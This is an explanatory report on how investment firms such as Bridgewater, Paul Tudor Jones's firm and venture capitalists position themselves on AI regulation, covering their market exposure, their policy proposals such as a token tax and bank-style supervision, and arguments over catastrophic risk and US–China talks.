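# Investment firms and AI policy: why some call for regulation, why others resist it, and what they stand to gain

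## The investors in the debate and what they stand to lose

Investment firms are on both sides of the debate over how governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2025, some have asked for new rules, citing catastrophic accidents, cyberattacks and mass job loss. Bridgewater Associates, an American hedge fund firm that manages money for large institutions, made the fullest case for them in August 2026. Other investors, especially venture capital firms, have funded political campaigns against new rules.

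The word "investor" covers businesses that earn their living in very different ways, and investors use "AI risk" for at least four different dangers.

### Who the investors are

A hedge fund is a lightly regulated fund for wealthy and institutional clients that can bet on prices falling as well as rising. The traditional fee, known as "two and twenty", is 2% of the clients' money each year plus 20% of any profit, though many funds now charge somewhat less. A fund that runs $1 billion and gains 10% in a year collects about $20 million for managing the money and another $20 million as its share of the profit. After a losing year it still takes the 2%, but under most contracts it gets no share of profits until clients have recovered their losses. Funds hold positions for anywhere from seconds to years. Clients can typically ask for their money back every month or quarter.

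A hedge fund can profit from a falling share price by borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back for less before returning them to the lender. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell from a record $239.24 on 6 October 2026 to $125.53 on 20 November, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网, in *养老金5780亿豪赌AI Nvidia暴跌冲击退休体系* (2026). A fund that sold borrowed shares at the peak and bought them back at the low would have made about $114 per share, minus the cost of borrowing. Hardly anyone times a trade that well, and if the price rises instead, the potential loss is unlimited. Hedge funds are also not necessarily betting against AI. Technology is the largest sector in their share portfolios, according to a Bloomberg analysis summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026).

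An asset manager also invests other people's money for a fee, but often through index funds, which hold every share in a market in proportion to each company's size. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are among the largest, and their clients range from pension funds to people saving a few hundred dollars a month. A cheap index fund charges between 0.03% and 0.1% a year, or $300,000 to $1 million on $1 billion. A fund whose staff choose the shares might charge 0.6%. An index fund cannot sell Nvidia even if its managers think the price is too high. It keeps the shares for as long as they stay in the index, which may be decades. When the market falls, its fee income falls too, and an ordinary index fund has no way to gain from the decline.

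Asset owners invest for their own beneficiaries. The main examples are pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings. They earn no fees but pay many. A large public pension fund might spend 0.5% of its assets a year, or $5 million per $1 billion, much of it on outside managers. The fund's own staff earn salaries and sometimes bonuses. The fund has to plan decades ahead, since a teacher who joins at 25 may still be drawing a pension at 85. Asset owners seldom bet on falling prices themselves, but many invest some of their money in hedge funds that do.

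Pension funds that worry about relying on a few big companies can own less of them. Three large funds held a smaller share of their money in American companies than the global index would imply, according to a Financial Times survey that the Chinese site 金融界 reported in *全球超级养老金集体减配美股，AI集中度敲响警钟！* (2026). The three were the Australian Retirement Trust (about $260 billion), Canada's La Caisse ($388 billion) and Britain's People's Pension (about £45 billion). Large funds in the survey stressed that they had not turned against AI as an investment, but they worried that a global portfolio, meant to spread risk across countries and industries, was turning into a holding in the same few companies.

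Venture capital firms buy stakes in young private companies, using money that asset owners and rich individuals commit for about ten years. The usual fee is again 2% and 20%, but the 2% applies, at least in the early years, to all the money clients have promised, whether or not the firm has invested it. The firm normally collects its 20% only after it has sold companies and returned the clients' original money. If a $1 billion fund ends with $3 billion, the firm gets 20% of the $2 billion profit, or $400 million. A venture fund has almost no way to profit from a fall in a start-up's value, because nobody lends out shares in private start-ups. It needs a buyer or a stock-market listing, and some very large listings are close. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has filed to go public, and investors have told its banks that a fair value might be $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion, 凤凰网 reported.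 Its rival OpenAI has filed confidentially.

All of these types of investor can manage the same person's savings. A nurse's pension fund, for example, may invest in an index fund, a venture fund and a hedge fund that is betting against the companies in the other two.

### Four dangers under one name

An investor can think AI shares are overpriced and still believe in the technology. Even if AI does everything its makers promise, people who paid too much for the shares will lose money, as buyers of internet shares did in early 2000. Ray Dalio, who founded Bridgewater and no longer runs it, holds both views. He said in September 2026 that AI will be one of the great forces for productivity and also "a bubble that is going to have devastating effects", as Pringle (2026) reported in *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio*.

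Financial-stability risk is the danger that losses spread through banks and markets and damage the wider economy, including people who never owned an AI share. Losses spread between markets in the first week of November 2026. Investors feared that Democrats newly elected in the US midterms would slow the building of data centres, and American shares fell. By that Friday the selling had triggered an automatic trading halt in Seoul and pushed Tokyo and Taipei into bear markets, meaning falls of at least 20% from their peaks.

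Debt makes falling share prices more dangerous, because a borrower owes the same amount whatever its shares are worth. By 12 October, technology companies had issued $296 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2026, more than any other industry outside finance, according to 凤凰网's summary. Their share of new high-yield bonds, which are riskier, had nearly tripled since 2025, to 19.7%. In *Understanding AI's More Dangerous Phase*, a note from early 2026, Bridgewater's co-chief investment officer Greg Jensen wrote that a large enough fall in the stock market would also lead households to spend less and leave companies with fewer ways to raise money, as happened in 2000.

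Labour displacement is the loss of jobs or hours because AI does the work. In June 2026, Jensen called it "one of the most plausible downside risks" in *Assessing AI's Near-Term Effects on the Labor Market*, but he did not expect widespread losses that year. According to Reuters' summary of the research, *AI-driven labor displacement risks to remain low in near term, Bridgewater says* (2026), scarce computing capacity and a resilient economy were limiting displacement. Fewer than 20% of US firms had used AI in any part of their business over a two-week period, and more than 90% of those that had saw no effect on employment in the previous six months.

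Catastrophic risk is the danger of an AI-related event that kills many people or disables essential systems. Jensen raised it on a podcast on 11 September 2026, as the Chinese site 东方财富网 reported in *桥水基金高管：或许要“闹出人命后”人类才会出手遏制AI* (2026). He compared the moment to February 2020, early in the covid pandemic, and said history suggests that people will not act until AI starts killing someone, which he was sure it would. A cyberattack can be an ordinary business loss, if it empties a company's bank account, or a catastrophe, if it shuts down a country's hospitals for a month. Michael Cembalest, a strategist at J.P. Morgan Asset & Wealth Management, warned in *Patchmageddon* (2026) of a race to repair software flaws before attackers exploit them.

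So Jensen's mild short-term forecast in June, about jobs, does not conflict with the grim one in September, about deaths. Some of the dangers even have opposing causes. Mass job loss requires AI that works well and spreads quickly, whereas a crash in AI shares would most likely happen because the technology earned less than buyers had hoped. A crash would not necessarily make AI safer. In July 2026 Jensen expected AI companies to run short of capital "even as model progress likely continues", according to the summary on Bridgewater's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

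Jensen and his fellow investment chiefs wrote in Bridgewater's *Taking Stock of the New Paradigm* (2026) that regulation can make harmful outcomes less likely, but could also disrupt the boom in AI spending by lowering returns or making investors less certain of them. November's sell-off, which began with the mere prospect of slower data-centre construction, suggests that their concern was justified.

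### How much money rides on AI

The S&P 500, the main index of American shares, covers about 500 large companies. AI-related firms made up roughly 25% of its value when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022 and close to 45% by April 2026, according to Goldman Sachs figures in investingLive's *AI stocks near 45% of S&P 500 weight, Goldman flags rising concentration* (2026). Bianco (2026) calculated in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* that the share had reached 48.68% by October. Someone with $10,000 in an S&P 500 index fund therefore had nearly $4,900 in AI-related firms, even if they had not chosen to invest in AI.

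That last figure depends on what counts as AI. Bianco used Cembalest's list of 41 companies, which includes eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. A cruder measure avoids this problem by counting the ten largest companies in the index, whatever their business. They made up about 38% of the index in July 2026, some ten percentage points more than the leaders of the dot-com era did, according to Chase's *Economic outlook*. Both figures predate the autumn sell-off, which had cut the value of AI shares by $6 trillion by mid-November, according to International Business Times' *AI Stocks Lose $6 Trillion. Pension Funds Face Hidden Exposure Risks* (2026). AI's share of the index has probably fallen since, though by less than the $6 trillion might suggest if other shares fell too.

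American state and local pension funds hold between $578 billion and $707 billion in AI-related shares, according to an estimate by the Equable Institute, which studies public pensions, reported in *'There is no escaping'* (John, 2026). The upper figure is 11% of the funds' total assets. Bloomberg put 44% of pension money in shares in technology companies, a higher percentage because it counted all technology companies and left out the bonds, property and other assets that pension funds also own. The value of a single fund's holdings can still swing widely. The California Public Employees' Retirement System held 46 million Nvidia shares at the end of June. If it kept them all, 中财网's figures imply that they were worth about $11 billion at the October peak and $5.8 billion on 20 November. Taxpayers may have to cover the shortfall if a public fund can't pay the pensions it has promised.

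The other measure of exposure is capital spending, the money companies put into lasting assets, here mainly data centres, chips and power. In early 2026 Jensen expected Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to invest $650 billion that year, up from $410 billion in 2025. The companies have since raised their plans, and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up their guidance to investors at the end of October and got $720 billion to $740 billion.

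| Company | Planned 2026 spending, as of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |

The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, also put their total for the year above $720 billion, nearly three times the total two years earlier. Bloomberg's total is higher, at more than $850 billion, because it covers six companies.

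Even investors who own no AI shares are exposed to spending on this scale. Bridgewater estimated that by July 2026 it was driving about a quarter of the world's economic growth. Jensen thought it would add one percentage point to American growth in 2026, twice what it added in 2025.

### Main interventions by investors, 2023 to 2026

- 6 June 2023: Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, publishes *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay against restricting AI development.
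- 30 November 2023: Bridgewater's *Assessing the implications of a productivity miracle* (2023) calls destructive uses of AI a pressing short-term risk, then sets them aside to study growth.
- 28 February 2024: Norway's sovereign wealth fund backs a shareholder proposal that Apple report on its use of AI; the proposal fails.
- 10 September 2024: Jensen argues that the AI bubble still lies ahead, as Bridgewater's list of its research records.
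- 25 June 2025: The hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones, in *Why AI Rings Every One of My Alarm Bells* (2025), asks for federal AI rules and safety talks with China.
- August 2025: Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI rules.
- 12 September 2025: Dalio says AI will widen inequality so far that governments will need a redistribution policy, Fortune (2025) reports.
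- December 2025: Jensen warns that the race to spend on AI has entered a more dangerous phase.
- 1 June 2026: Bridgewater expects AI-driven job losses to stay limited for the year.
- 22 July 2026: Cembalest warns of AI-driven cyberattacks.
- 28 July 2026: Jensen, in *A Critical Time for AI* (2026), says that growing safety risks make the case for regulation.
- 4 August 2026: Bridgewater publishes its policy paper, *Our Thoughts on What Is Likely the Most Important Policy Decision of Our Lifetime*.
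- 11 September 2026: Jensen predicts that governments will not act until AI kills people.
- September 2026: Jensen proposes bank-style supervision of any company with over 5% of US or global computing capacity, as 杨 reports in *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源，桥水：应对AI算力巨头进行监管*.
- 22 September 2026: Dalio calls AI both a productivity force and a bubble.
- 5 October 2026: The New York Post reports that Bridgewater has pitched its proposals informally to policymakers of both parties, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI "Token Tax"* (2026).

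## Bridgewater's case for immediate policy action

Greg Jensen and Nir Bar Dea, Bridgewater's chief executive, published their policy paper with their colleagues Danny DeBois and Alexa Rozario on 4 August 2026. They want governments to act immediately because they fear AI will otherwise cause catastrophic accidents and widespread social disruption. They do not want to stop the technology. According to the summary in Bridgewater's *Research & Insights*, they consider early action necessary to realise AI's "full potential".

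### The argument

The case rests on a forecast of how capable AI will become. In a Bridgewater paper (2024), Jensen recalled that at the end of 2022 he believed machines would be able to compete with human intelligence on most tasks within five to seven years, or between late 2027 and late 2029. The policy paper came out less than a year and a half before the earlier date.

If he is right, the same progress in AI brings both the gains and the dangers. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix them or help a criminal break in. A model that can do an accountant's whole job makes accounting cheaper but may put accountants out of work.

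Jobs are central to the argument because most people receive their share of what the economy produces through wages. If a company replaces an employee who earns $60,000 a year with an AI service that costs $20,000, and produces as much as before, the AI supplier receives $20,000 and the remaining $40,000 goes to the company's owners or, through lower prices, to its customers. The employee has to look for another job. In the past, people who lost work to machines mostly found other work eventually, but that becomes harder if AI can do most of the new jobs too. Bridgewater warned in early 2026 that a small group could capture the productivity benefits of AI while workers bore the costs, with "sharper political consequences".

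Jensen and his co-authors also think that taxes favour AI over human workers. They argue that AI-generated work should not have this advantage, according to Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits*. An American employer pays payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, which brings the cost of a $60,000 employee to $64,590 before benefits. Replacing that employee with a $62,000 AI service would save the company $2,590, even though the service costs more than the employee's wage.

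That reasoning applies only when the AI service and the employee cost about the same. If the AI service costs $20,000, the company will replace the employee whether or not there is a payroll tax. Taxing the two equally could slow some replacements and raise money for people who lose their jobs, but it could not preserve work that AI does far more cheaply.

Bridgewater doubts that market prices reflect what is coming, although in principle they could give an early warning, since investors who expected trouble would sell. According to Bridgewater's summary of their January 2026 research, Jensen, DeBois and their colleague Adam Zimbler wrote that markets had not priced in many of the indirect economic effects of AI investment. Prices are an even poorer guide to accidents, because the people an accident harms may own no shares in the company that caused it.

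AI companies have strong reasons not to slow down. In early 2026 Jensen, in *How We're Processing AI's More Dangerous Phase*, described an "existential pressure" on the largest of them to invest as fast as physically possible. He was writing about data centres, but the same pressure affects safety. A lab that spends three more months testing a model pays for the whole delay and may lose customers to a rival. If it skips the tests and something goes badly wrong, people outside the company suffer most of the harm. A rule that binds every lab removes the competitive advantage of skimping on safety, at least within one country.

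Countries are also racing each other. Bridgewater noted that Bar Dea spoke at Davos in January 2026 of an accelerating technological arms race. The firm pairs this race with what it calls "modern mercantilism", in which states put national self-interest ahead of global cooperation. Such governments will hesitate to restrain their own AI companies, which makes voluntary restraint by the companies even less likely. Competition between countries is also a problem for Bridgewater's own proposals, since an American tax or inspection would not slow a Chinese lab.

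Competition may not limit the power of the winners either. Jensen warned that within a few years a handful of companies could control a large share of the world's computing capacity, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. High profits normally attract new competitors, but a newcomer to AI would have to match companies that together invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

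Hedgeweek reported that Jensen and Bar Dea think all of this will be considerably harder to address once AI is embedded in businesses and society. A bank that has replaced its call-centre staff with AI cannot rehire them in a week, and it will oppose any rule that threatens the service it depends on. AI companies will also have more money to fight new rules. This explains how Jensen could forecast limited job losses for 2026 and still call for action that summer. If rules are easier to set before most companies depend on AI, it makes sense to set them while job losses are still limited.

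Lawmakers who act early have to guess how AI will develop. A tax designed around the AI products of 2026 may suit those of 2029 badly, and by then agencies and companies will have organised themselves around it. The argument for acting early is therefore much stronger for measures that governments can easily reverse, such as interviewing staff at AI labs, than for a large new tax.

### What the firm asks for

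Jensen and his colleagues have made five main proposals:

- **Token tax:** charge for the use of AI models, measured by tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) or by price, at a rate of perhaps 35%.
- **Citizen shareholding:** use the money to buy shares in leading AI companies and give them to the public.
- **Equal tax treatment:** end the tax advantage of AI over human labour, possibly by cutting taxes on workers.
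- **Bank-style supervision:** watch companies with more than about 5% of US or global computing capacity more closely.
- **Safety interviews:** have government staff regularly question employees at AI labs about the risks of new models and what the labs are doing about them.

The shareholding plan is an alternative to universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Jensen argues that shares would give people a larger part in the economy and leave politicians less control over how and when people receive the benefits. A future Congress could cut a cash payment in its next budget much more easily than it could take back shares that millions of people already own. But someone who loses a job needs rent money that month, and shares help only if the owner can sell them or they pay a dividend.

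Supervisors already watch systemically important banks, those whose failure could damage the whole financial system, more strictly than others. Jensen wants similar treatment for the largest holders of computing capacity. The interviews deal more directly with catastrophic accidents, since a lab's employees may know about an alarming test result long before outsiders do. The tax and the shares are mainly a response to lost jobs and concentrated wealth, and would do little to prevent an accident.

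### From a productivity miracle to a policy paper

Bridgewater first studied how much richer AI might make the world. In the November 2023 paper, Jensen and his colleagues asked what would happen if cognitive tasks could be done at zero marginal cost, meaning that each additional task cost nothing. They thought an extreme scenario could bring "explosive growth".

Bridgewater was cautious about the AI tools of the time. It wrote that AI scored highly on the American law school admission test, medical board exams and the firm's own tests for investors, but that doing the whole job of a lawyer, doctor or investor was much harder. In most areas, the tools still needed a fair amount of human help with complex tasks. The firm thought many of the obstacles could be overcome, some within a few years, after which machines would do many intellectual jobs more reliably than people.

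In May 2024, Jensen wrote that AI investment was not yet a major driver of economic growth but looked ready to rise rapidly. That September, he argued that an AI bubble was still to come, because the greatest bubbles need a transformational technology and the right economic and monetary conditions, and both were now present. His forecast expressed enthusiasm as much as a sense of danger, and he summed up AI's prospects in Bridgewater's paper as "we ain't seen nothing yet".

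By late 2025 he thought that the spending race had entered a more dangerous phase. Jensen listed four ways the build-out could go wrong, none of which he considered the most likely outcome:

- The companies might fail to raise the enormous amounts of capital they needed.
- A breakthrough in how companies supply computing power could make much of the new data-centre capacity obsolete.
- Large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, could stop improving without a new approach.
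- In the longer term, a populist backlash could bring much more aggressive regulation, especially as more households faced rising power prices.

That list included regulation as a threat to the AI boom but left out catastrophic accidents. In early 2026 the firm still wrote about government action mainly as something that could hurt investors, such as antitrust action to keep the winners of the AI race from accumulating too much power. By September, Jensen was asking governments to act against that concentration of power.

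The firm's published work changed direction in July 2026. On July 28, in a call about AIA Labs, the Bridgewater unit that builds AI for investing, Jensen said that models had kept growing more capable and that the increased safety risks justified regulation. Bridgewater published its policy paper a week later. Growing concern about accidents seems to explain the timing better than concern about job losses, since in June Jensen still expected few job losses that year.

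Jensen still regards regulation as a cost. On the same July call, he listed it with slow adoption and cheaper competitors as a threat to the revenue of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models. A day earlier, he and his fellow investment chiefs had warned clients that regulation could unsettle AI spending. This view is compatible with supporting immediate action if the alternative to moderate rules now is harsher rules later, after an accident or a wave of public anger. His forecast of a populist backlash supports this reading, but it is an inference from his work, and he is not known to have made the argument himself.

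Jensen's interest in the subject also predates the paper. He joined Bridgewater in 1996 and founded AIA Labs at the start of 2023 to build "a wholly artificial investor that can outcompete humans". According to Bridgewater's *Greg Jensen* profile, he supports charitable work on the safe development of AI and on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. His years of trying to replace human investors with a machine give him good reason to take job losses seriously, but may also make him too ready to assume that machines will replace people in other professions.

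### The public campaign

Investment firms usually write for their clients, but within ten days of the paper, Jensen and Bar Dea were writing for the general public. In a guest essay for The New York Times on 14 August, they argued that choices made now would determine whether the benefits of AI were broadly shared. In a conversation on 27 August with Jim Haskel, who edits the firm's daily research letter, they discussed regulation, the risk of a major safety incident, and how to prepare for job losses.

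Jensen was blunter on the podcast of 11 September, where he compared the present with February 2020 and said that, judging by history, only deaths would bring action. He added that it would be much better to start dealing with the problem before then, 东方财富网 reported. The Chinese site also noted that he had invested early in the industry and was not a technophobe. *Chief Of World's Largest Hedge Fund Says AI Could Kill People* (McIntyre, 2026) called his reasoning "hard to dismiss".

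The comparison with covid is a good warning about delay. In February 2020 most people outside China were living normally, and a few weeks later many of them could not leave home. When a danger grows quickly, anyone who waits for visible damage will act too late. But epidemiologists could already count patients and estimate how fast the virus was spreading, and nobody has a comparable count for AI disasters. The comparison is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't justify Jensen's certainty that the deaths will come.

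Good examples support his claim about history. In 1938, the US Congress required drug makers to show that new medicines were safe, a year after a poisonous medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. With AI, however, Reuters reported in July 2026 that the US government had already stepped up its oversight of new models to identify potential threats, amid concern about national security. That may be far less than Jensen wants, but it came before the deaths he predicts.

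Six days after the podcast, Jensen argued for bank-style supervision in an interview with The Information, a technology news site. He also described the AI investor that Bridgewater is building, which has "human-driven risk controls".

In October, Bridgewater's argument became partly geopolitical. In *Managing CIO Greg Jensen Shares Our Global Outlook*, Jensen says that AI and modern mercantilism are reinforcing each other, concentrating power and speeding up change. He also showed that different markets were pricing in very different futures. If those futures are incompatible, some of the prices must be wrong, which is another reason not to rely on markets for a warning.

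Less than three months after calling for action, Jensen and Bar Dea outlined principles for good regulation in a guest essay in The Economist on 26 October. They also challenged sceptics who doubt that new rules are needed. Two days later the firm publicised an interview in which Bar Dea and Bloomberg's David Rubenstein discussed how AI is reshaping investing and society.

### The talks in Washington

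Bridgewater also made its case privately, in informal discussions with policymakers from both parties in Washington, Hedgeweek reported on 6 October, following a New York Post report. The discussions covered disruption to the labour market and the concentration of economic power in a few AI companies. HedgeCo.Net described this as a move from publishing research to "actively lobbying".

Neither outlet named the policymakers or reported how they responded. The firm can get a hearing from both parties, as expected of a company that manages more than $100 billion, but the talks are not evidence that any official supports the token tax or the other proposals. Critics have asked whether the government could practically measure AI use for tax purposes, and whether buying AI shares would amount to more public support for the industry. Bridgewater has acknowledged that the taxes and rules it recommends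 would also apply to it.

One of Bridgewater's ideas, public ownership in AI firms, has prominent supporters who reached it separately. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced legislation to give the public a 50% stake in AI firms, according to LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, an essay that favours using taxes to achieve public ownership. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Sanders and agreed in principle with some public ownership, but not as much as 50%. President Trump also said he liked the idea.

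Trump and Altman soon indicated that the administration was working on a voluntary arrangement. The AI companies could then decide how large a stake, if any, to offer the public. Bridgewater's plan would instead give the government a steady source of money through a token tax, which it could use to buy shares on the open market without the companies' consent.

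## Fund managers who want governments to contain dangerous AI

Bridgewater's proposals deal mostly with jobs and wealth. Paul Tudor Jones, another American hedge fund manager, worries more that AI will kill enormous numbers of people, and he thinks only governments can prevent it. Jones became known for profiting from the 1987 stock-market crash. His firm, Tudor Investment Corporation, bets on interest rates, currencies and whole markets, and Bloomberg's *Paul Tudor Jones Fears AI Job Losses Will Worsen Social Division* (2025) put its size at $16 billion.

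### The vote at a private conference

On 6 May 2025, Jones told the business channel CNBC about a small technology conference he had attended. Forty "notables" gathered "out west" about two weeks earlier, according to a summary in Ground News' *Paul Tudor Jones Fears AI Job Losses Will Worsen Social Division*. They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it.

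In one session, participants had to agree or disagree that there was a 10% chance of AI killing half of humanity within 20 years. Transcript excerpts in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Chance AI Kills Off 50% Of Humanity Within Next 20 Years* quote Jones as saying that the "vast majority of the room" disagreed. But four developers of AI models who had just spoken on a panel all agreed, according to his account in Axios' *Paul Tudor Jones issues warnings about AI, tariffs* (2025). Podcast Digest's *Legendary Trader Paul Tudor Jones on AI Risk, Bubbles and Buffett* reports that he later said the four each came from a different top-four lab.

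Half of humanity is about four billion people. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over 20 years would mean roughly a 0.5% chance each year.

The vote is weak evidence for that figure. Nobody asked the participants for estimates, so someone who put the chance at 2% would have stood with those who put it at zero, and someone who put it at 40% would probably have stood with the four developers. At most, the vote shows that the four took the danger very seriously. Axios found Jones vague about the developers' reasons, though he mentioned "biohacking" and weapons. The Chatham House rule also makes it hard for anyone outside the room to ask them.

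In his June 2025 essay, Jones described the vote but mentioned only the four developers, not the majority. The developers may well have understood AI better than the others did. But whether AI could kill four billion people also depends on how diseases spread and how well health services respond, and building AI models doesn't make anyone an expert on that. One developer told the conference that, without guardrails, AI would make it far easier to turn a virus into a weapon. But Stephanie Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Axios that running better biological data through AI could also help health services catch an outbreak while it was still small.

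### Four requests to Washington

In the CNBC interview, Jones said he wanted President Trump to "get in the game" and regulate AI. He predicted that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would probably arrive within four years. He also complained that large language models had been around for 30 months without controls like those of the Atomic Energy Commission, which he said the United States took 18 months to form after the first atomic bombs.

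In his essay, published seven weeks later, Jones made four requests. The most urgent was to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a large budget bill then before Congress. He compared the moratorium to selling an option, which in finance means taking a small payment now for agreeing to cover a possibly huge loss later. He blamed every major financial disaster of his career on someone who had "sold optionality" on something they didn't fully understand. The insurer AIG, for example, collected fees for insuring mortgage investments until the housing market collapsed, and in 2008 the US government had to rescue it.

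The moratorium would have been a similar trade, with states giving up the right to enforce their own AI rules for ten years, whatever they learned in the meantime, in the hope of faster innovation. The argument is strong because it does not depend on the 10% figure. Someone who thinks AI is probably safe can still want the power to act if it turns out not to be. Six days after the essay appeared, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill, although the fight over state laws continued.

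Jones also wanted a federal law requiring watermarks on everything AI generates, with criminal penalties for AI fraud and intent to harm. A watermark is a signal that software can detect in text, images or sound. A text model can leave one by choosing certain words slightly more often than usual. Watermarks help identify a fake news photo made by a company's model if nobody tampers with it, but they help much less against a determined fraudster, who can rewrite the text or run a model that leaves no watermark.

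The third request was for a bipartisan commission on how to share the gains from AI. Jones wrote that over 92% of productivity gains in the previous 45 years had gone to shareholders rather than workers. In his worst case, mass unemployment bankrupts many states and cities, and a federal government with debts above 120% of national income cannot borrow enough to save them. Bonds then crash, causing shares to fall too.

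Finally, he asked for talks with China on shared safety rules, to protect the world from "mistakes and bad actors".

Only the last request has much to do with the deaths Jones fears. A watermark would not stop anyone from using AI to design a virus, and building biological weapons is already a crime. A commission on productivity would deal with money. His comparison with nuclear power implies much more drastic measures, because the Atomic Energy Commission owned the country's bomb material and the plants that made it. He did not ask the government to own AI models, or even to test them before release.

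He has kept pressing for watermarks. In May 2026 he told CNBC that regulation was already late and that America needed to "do it tomorrow", Aesop Academy (2026) reported. He added that 80% of those at a recent gathering of model makers and AI experts supported regulation. "Regulation" can mean anything from a label on a picture to a ban on new models, so the figure doesn't show which rules they supported.

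### Containing a "third superpower"

Jones went further in a Wall Street Journal article in September 2026, about two weeks before Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, finished a summit in Washington. He called AI a "third superpower" that the two leaders must contain together.

Many American opponents of strict AI rules see China as the main danger and argue that any American restraint will help it win. Jones rejected that view in 2025, when he put the odds of who might use AI to imperil humanity at "5% China and 95% others", including terrorists and radicals. He reasoned that no leader strong enough to run a country would want to be remembered for ending humanity.

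Those odds are as hard to check as the 10%, and the reasoning behind them covers only deliberate attacks. A government that would never choose to end humanity might still cause a disaster by rushing out a model it didn't understand. That risk strengthens the case for talks, because each country has a reason to care about the other's mistakes.

Whether the US and China can make a deal depends on what kind of threat they think AI is. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) contrasts two possibilities. If AI is like a missile, each government wants more of it than the other has, and promises to stop are hard to trust. If it is like a pathogen, an escape in either country threatens both, so each government would prefer to hold back as long as the other did too. The main problem would then be checking that the other side was holding back. AI has features of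 both, since the same model might help one army win a war and help a terrorist make a disease that kills people in both countries.

Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, wrote that neither Trump nor Xi seemed interested in a joint slowdown, even though the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had said the United States and China must pace AI development to protect humanity. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, also thought a sweeping agreement unlikely but saw a possible opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The summit ended on 25 September with a two-month extension of the countries' trade truce. Two days later, Yang was still urging both countries to change how they treated AI risk.

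Narrow cooperation is closer to what Jones asked for in 2025 than to containing a superpower. The two governments could, for example, agree to warn each other about serious accidents without agreeing on how fast to build AI.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner shares Jones's belief that advanced AI is too dangerous to leave to private companies, but his view of China is nearly the opposite. He worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the company dismissed him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays in which he argued that AI could match human experts by 2027. He thought such systems could then do AI research themselves and make a decade of progress in a year or less.

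Aschenbrenner wanted the US government to help labs protect their models and research secrets from foreign spies, because a rival that stole them could catch up. He expected the government to be running the development of superintelligence as a national security project by 2027 or 2028, because he did not think a start-up could handle it. He also wanted America to build the necessary data centres and power plants quickly, and to loosen environmental and permitting rules that hindered their construction.

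He regarded an American lead as a safety measure. The United States can spend several months checking a dangerous model without falling behind China if it is two years ahead, but not if it is two months ahead. He thought that once America was clearly winning, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits, whereas Jones would begin talks now.

The weakness of Aschenbrenner's plan is that a lead creates time for safety only if the government that holds it decides to slow down. A government that has spent years racing may be reluctant to stop, and its rival has good reason to speed up when it sees what is happening. Jones's plan also depends on goodwill, because two rivals would have to keep an agreement that neither can easily check.

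Aschenbrenner also started a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, to invest based on his forecast. Its early backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. By mid-2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. Its filings that year listed shares or options in the chipmakers Intel and Broadcom, the power producer Vistra, and Core Scientific, a former bitcoin miner that hosts AI computers. All four companies stood to gain if data centres were built quickly.

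In such filings, a large American investment manager has to list its US-listed shares and some options within 45 days of the end of each quarter, but not shares it has sold short or most stakes in private companies. It may have sold everything on the list by the time the public sees it. The holdings from 2025 fit the essay's forecast of soaring demand for chips and power, but they are much weaker evidence of whether Aschenbrenner still wants the government to take charge of the most capable models.

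### Does a small chance of ruin justify action?

Critics of these warnings can fairly object that fund managers are repeating odds they cannot derive. Jones told CNBC that he was "not a tech expert". He also quoted the developers' figure alongside Elon Musk's estimate of a 20% chance that AI will annihilate humanity, but citing both does not make either more reliable. The two figures describe different events, and Jones gave no deadline for Musk's.

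Jones replies that he knows how to manage risk, and that the people building AI call it dangerous themselves. A trader doesn't wait to reduce a position until there is proof that it will bankrupt the firm. Zhao (2026) applied the same principle to governments in *Donald Trump and Xi Jinping should align on AI*, arguing that "preparation must precede certainty" when harm could be irreversible.

The principle comes from the difference between a bet's average return and the chance of surviving it. A bet that earns 50% nineteen times out of twenty and loses everything the other time increases the money by an average of 42.5% per round. But a fund that stakes all its money on it 20 times in a row has a 36% chance of surviving. A sensible manager bets less or buys protection, even though this lowers the average profit.

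For a government, the rough test is whether *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *c*. Here *p* is the chance of disaster, *r* is the fraction of that chance a policy removes, *L* is the loss, and *c* is what the policy costs, measured in the same units as the loss. Suppose talks with China would remove just 1% of the danger. At the developers' odds, they would save four million lives on average:

10% × 1% × 4 billion = 4 million

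Even if the odds were a hundred times lower, the expected loss would still be 40,000 lives. Talks cost very little, so Jones doesn't need to know whether the chance is 10% or 0.1% to justify them. This reply works well for cheap measures that governments can reverse and that have a realistic chance of reducing the danger.

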